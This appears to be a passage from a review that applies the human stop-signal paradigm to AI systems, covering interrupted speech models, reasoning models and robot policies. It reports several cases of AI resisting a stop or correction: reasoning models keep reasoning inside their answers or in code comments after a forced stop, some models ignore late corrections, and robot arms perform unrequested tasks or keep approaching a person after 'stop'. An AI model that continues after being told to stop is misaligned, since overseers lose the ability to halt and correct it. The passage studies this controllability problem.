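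The rule more than doubled DeepSeek's accuracy on no-go decisions while barely reducing its accuracy on go decisions. This is better evidence of improved control than Astra's result, because the rule halved Astra's accuracy on go decisions, and Astra's small gain on no-go decisions could be due to chance.

Three OpenAI models made 62 of 72 no-go decisions and 288 of 306 go decisions correctly on 16 genetics projects whose instructions spelled out the consequences of a failed check. The low scores on the industrial projects therefore do not reflect a general limit on what these agents can do.

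### Interrupting a spoken reply

Full-duplex speech models listen while they talk, so a user can interrupt them mid-sentence. Tests of these interruptions measure cancellation, because the model has to stop a reply it has already started. A recording also shows when the voice stops, which is an advantage over the key-press task.

*Full-Duplex-Bench v1.5* (Lin, Kuan and colleagues, 2025) measured stop latency, the time from the start of the user's speech to when the model stops talking. The tests included real interruptions and three kinds of sound that the model should keep talking through. The table gives the average latencies in seconds.

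| Model | Interruption | "Uh-huh" and similar | User talking to someone else | Background speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Realtime | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Moshi | 1.16 | 0.42 | 0.87 | 0.54 |
| Freeze-Omni | 1.42 | 0.66 | 1.39 | 0.98 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Live | 2.20 | 0.66 | 1.69 | 0.95 |
| Nova Sonic | 2.25 | 0.64 | 1.77 | 1.05 |

GPT-4o Realtime stopped about as fast as people stop a key press, but it stopped just as fast for sounds it should have ignored. A simple detector that cuts the audio whenever anyone speaks could produce this pattern. After an "uh-huh", the model went back to its earlier reply 70% of the time, like the people in Statham and colleagues' experiment who paused for any second dot and then continued. After the user spoke to someone else, it did so only 2% of the time.

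The latencies of the other models are harder to interpret. Nova Sonic continued its reply after 98% of the "uh-huh" sounds, yet its average stop latency after these sounds was 0.64 seconds, so the measure may include ordinary pauses between phrases.

In *DuplexAct*, Dong, Tan and colleagues (2026) interrupted ten systems, including Moshi and Freeze-Omni again. All ten stopped for at least 94.7% of interruptions, but the time they took ranged from 0.96 seconds for Moshi to 5.20 seconds for Raon-SpeechChat. GPT-Realtime-2.1 took 1.61 seconds. When a sound did not call for a stop, Moshi kept talking only 47% of the time, the lowest rate of the ten, while Raon-SpeechChat had the highest rate, 92%. Systems that stopped more slowly tended to be better at talking through such sounds (rank correlation 0.84). Much of the difference in speed may therefore reflect how readily a system stops for any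 sound, as with the agents that had permission to stop.

*An LLM Is All You Need* (2026) describes a system that stops speaking sooner than Freeze-Omni and Moshi after an interruption, but then responds less often to what the user said. Stopping quickly is therefore weak evidence that a system has understood the interruption.

A long stop latency can also mean that the system did not react to the interruption and stopped only because its reply had ended. *MTR-DuplexBench* (2025) guards against this by first sampling a full reply, then interrupting between a quarter and half of the way through it. This timing makes it more likely that the interruption caused the silence. A system passes if it is silent within two seconds and responds once the user has finished, so a pass does not show whether it took 0.2 or 1.9 seconds to stop.

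### Interrupting a chain of reasoning

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps, often thousands of words, before they answer. In *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025) let several open-weight models work through mathematics and programming problems to the end. They then went back and intervened at points between 10% and 90% of the way through the reasoning.

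In a hard interruption, the researchers inserted the marker that ends the reasoning, so the model did not choose whether to stop. The interruption tested whether it would stay stopped. After early interruptions on difficult problems, the models often continued to reason inside their answers, which became up to ten times longer than usual. In programming problems, they sometimes reasoned in code comments.

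In a soft interruption, the models received a request such as "Please answer faster". Qwen3 and GPT-OSS mostly shortened their reasoning, while Magistral hardly changed. When the request came 90% of the way through, some models wrote more than they would have without it, because they also wrote about the request. On difficult problems, some models stopped reasoning almost at once and gave a wrong answer, and accuracy fell by up to 30%. Cutting the reasoning short is a form of cancellation, but the models still had to answer, so stopping very quickly could count as a failure.

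Wu and colleagues also inserted corrections to the problem. Accuracy fell by up to 60% when the corrections came late, often because the model treated the correction as doubtful and continued solving the original problem. This tests whether a model can change what it is doing, as the lander had to when the bomb appeared.

The models date from 2025. Wu and colleagues could not run the same tests on closed models because the providers do not let outsiders intervene in the models' reasoning.

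### Robots that receive a stop request

Many robots now use vision-language-action models, neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. In *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) tested whether six of these models could hold a simulated arm still when they had nothing to do, a test of restraint. When the instruction was empty, the arm started to move in all 200 trials of each model. Five of the models completed a task that nobody had asked for in 30.5% to 94% of trials.

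Adding the words "if no task is given do not move" stopped none of the six models. A separate check compared the movements a model planned for the given instruction with those it planned for an empty one, and held the arm still if they were nearly the same. This worked for five of the six models on empty or meaningless instructions. Training one model to hold still prevented it from completing unrequested tasks, but its arm drifted in two of three training runs. Jang and colleagues point out that the usual training data contain only demonstrated tasks, with no examples of doing nothing. A robot trained on such data may fail a stop-signal test simply because it has never learned to keep still.

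In *DeRail* (2026), researchers trained a model on the instruction "remain still" and then gave that instruction while the robot arm was moving. The arm often kept going, especially when the gripper was close to an object. In the main experiment, the researchers instead switched the instruction to a different task partway through. The model π0.5 completed the new task in 90% of trials when the switch came after 10 steps, 73% after 15, 52% after 20 and 34% after 25.

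These figures look like an inhibition function, but a late change also leaves the arm in an awkward position to start the second task, so some of the failures could occur after the arm has abandoned the first movement. The researchers also discarded movements that the model had planned but not yet carried out. A robot that finished its planned sequence first would have a ballistic stage and stop later.

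Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *HODAgent*, connected a language-model planner to a Unitree G1 humanoid robot. In one trial, a user asked the robot to find a person in black and wave to him. After the robot had moved forward three times, the person said "Stop approaching me!" One part of the system began to interpret the request while another continued with the plan, and 1.46 seconds after the request the robot started to move forward another 0.3 metres. The stop then took effect, and the robot did not come any closer or wave.

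This closely resembles a race between a go process and a stop process. The go process won the first time, so the stop process must have taken more than 1.46 seconds. In separate tests, the robot halted and recovered its balance in 9 of 10 trials and handled a spoken correction during movement in 6 of 10. With so few trials, the difference could be due to chance.

### What an SSRT would require

None of these studies reports an inhibition function or an SSRT, but several could produce them with additional data.

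| Study | What it tests | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | Judgement | An outside stop signal, and actions that take time |
| Zhang and colleagues | Judgement | The same |
| Lin and colleagues, Dong and colleagues | Cancellation of speech | Interruptions at set delays, and the time when each reply would have ended |
| Wu and colleagues | Cutting reasoning short | A plain instruction to stop, and the amount of reasoning after it on each trial |
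| Jang and colleagues | Restraint | A movement under way when the signal comes |
| *DeRail* | Changing or cancelling a movement | Success rates for "remain still" at each delay |
| Chen and colleagues | Cancellation of an approach | Many stop requests at set delays, each with a stopping time |

Testing reasoning models would require the least new equipment, because Wu and colleagues already control when the interruption comes and know from the first run when the reasoning would have ended. If a model always wrote 40 more words after an instruction to stop, it would fail to stop in time whenever fewer than 40 words of reasoning remained. Its SSRT would be 40 words, which a researcher could convert to seconds only for a particular computer.

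Speech systems could do a closer version of the human task. The end of a question would be the go signal, and the start of the reply would be the response. The five models that Lin and colleagues tested took between 1.35 and 2.75 seconds on average to respond to an interruption, which leaves ample time for a stop signal. The experimenter would say "don't answer" at various delays after the question and count how often the model started to speak anyway. If a model usually replied after 1.5 seconds, and half of the stops failed when the signal came 0.9 seconds after the question, its SSRT would be about 0.6 seconds. The experimenter could then compare this estimate with a direct measurement of how long the same model takes to fall silent in mid-reply, which is not possible in the key-press task.
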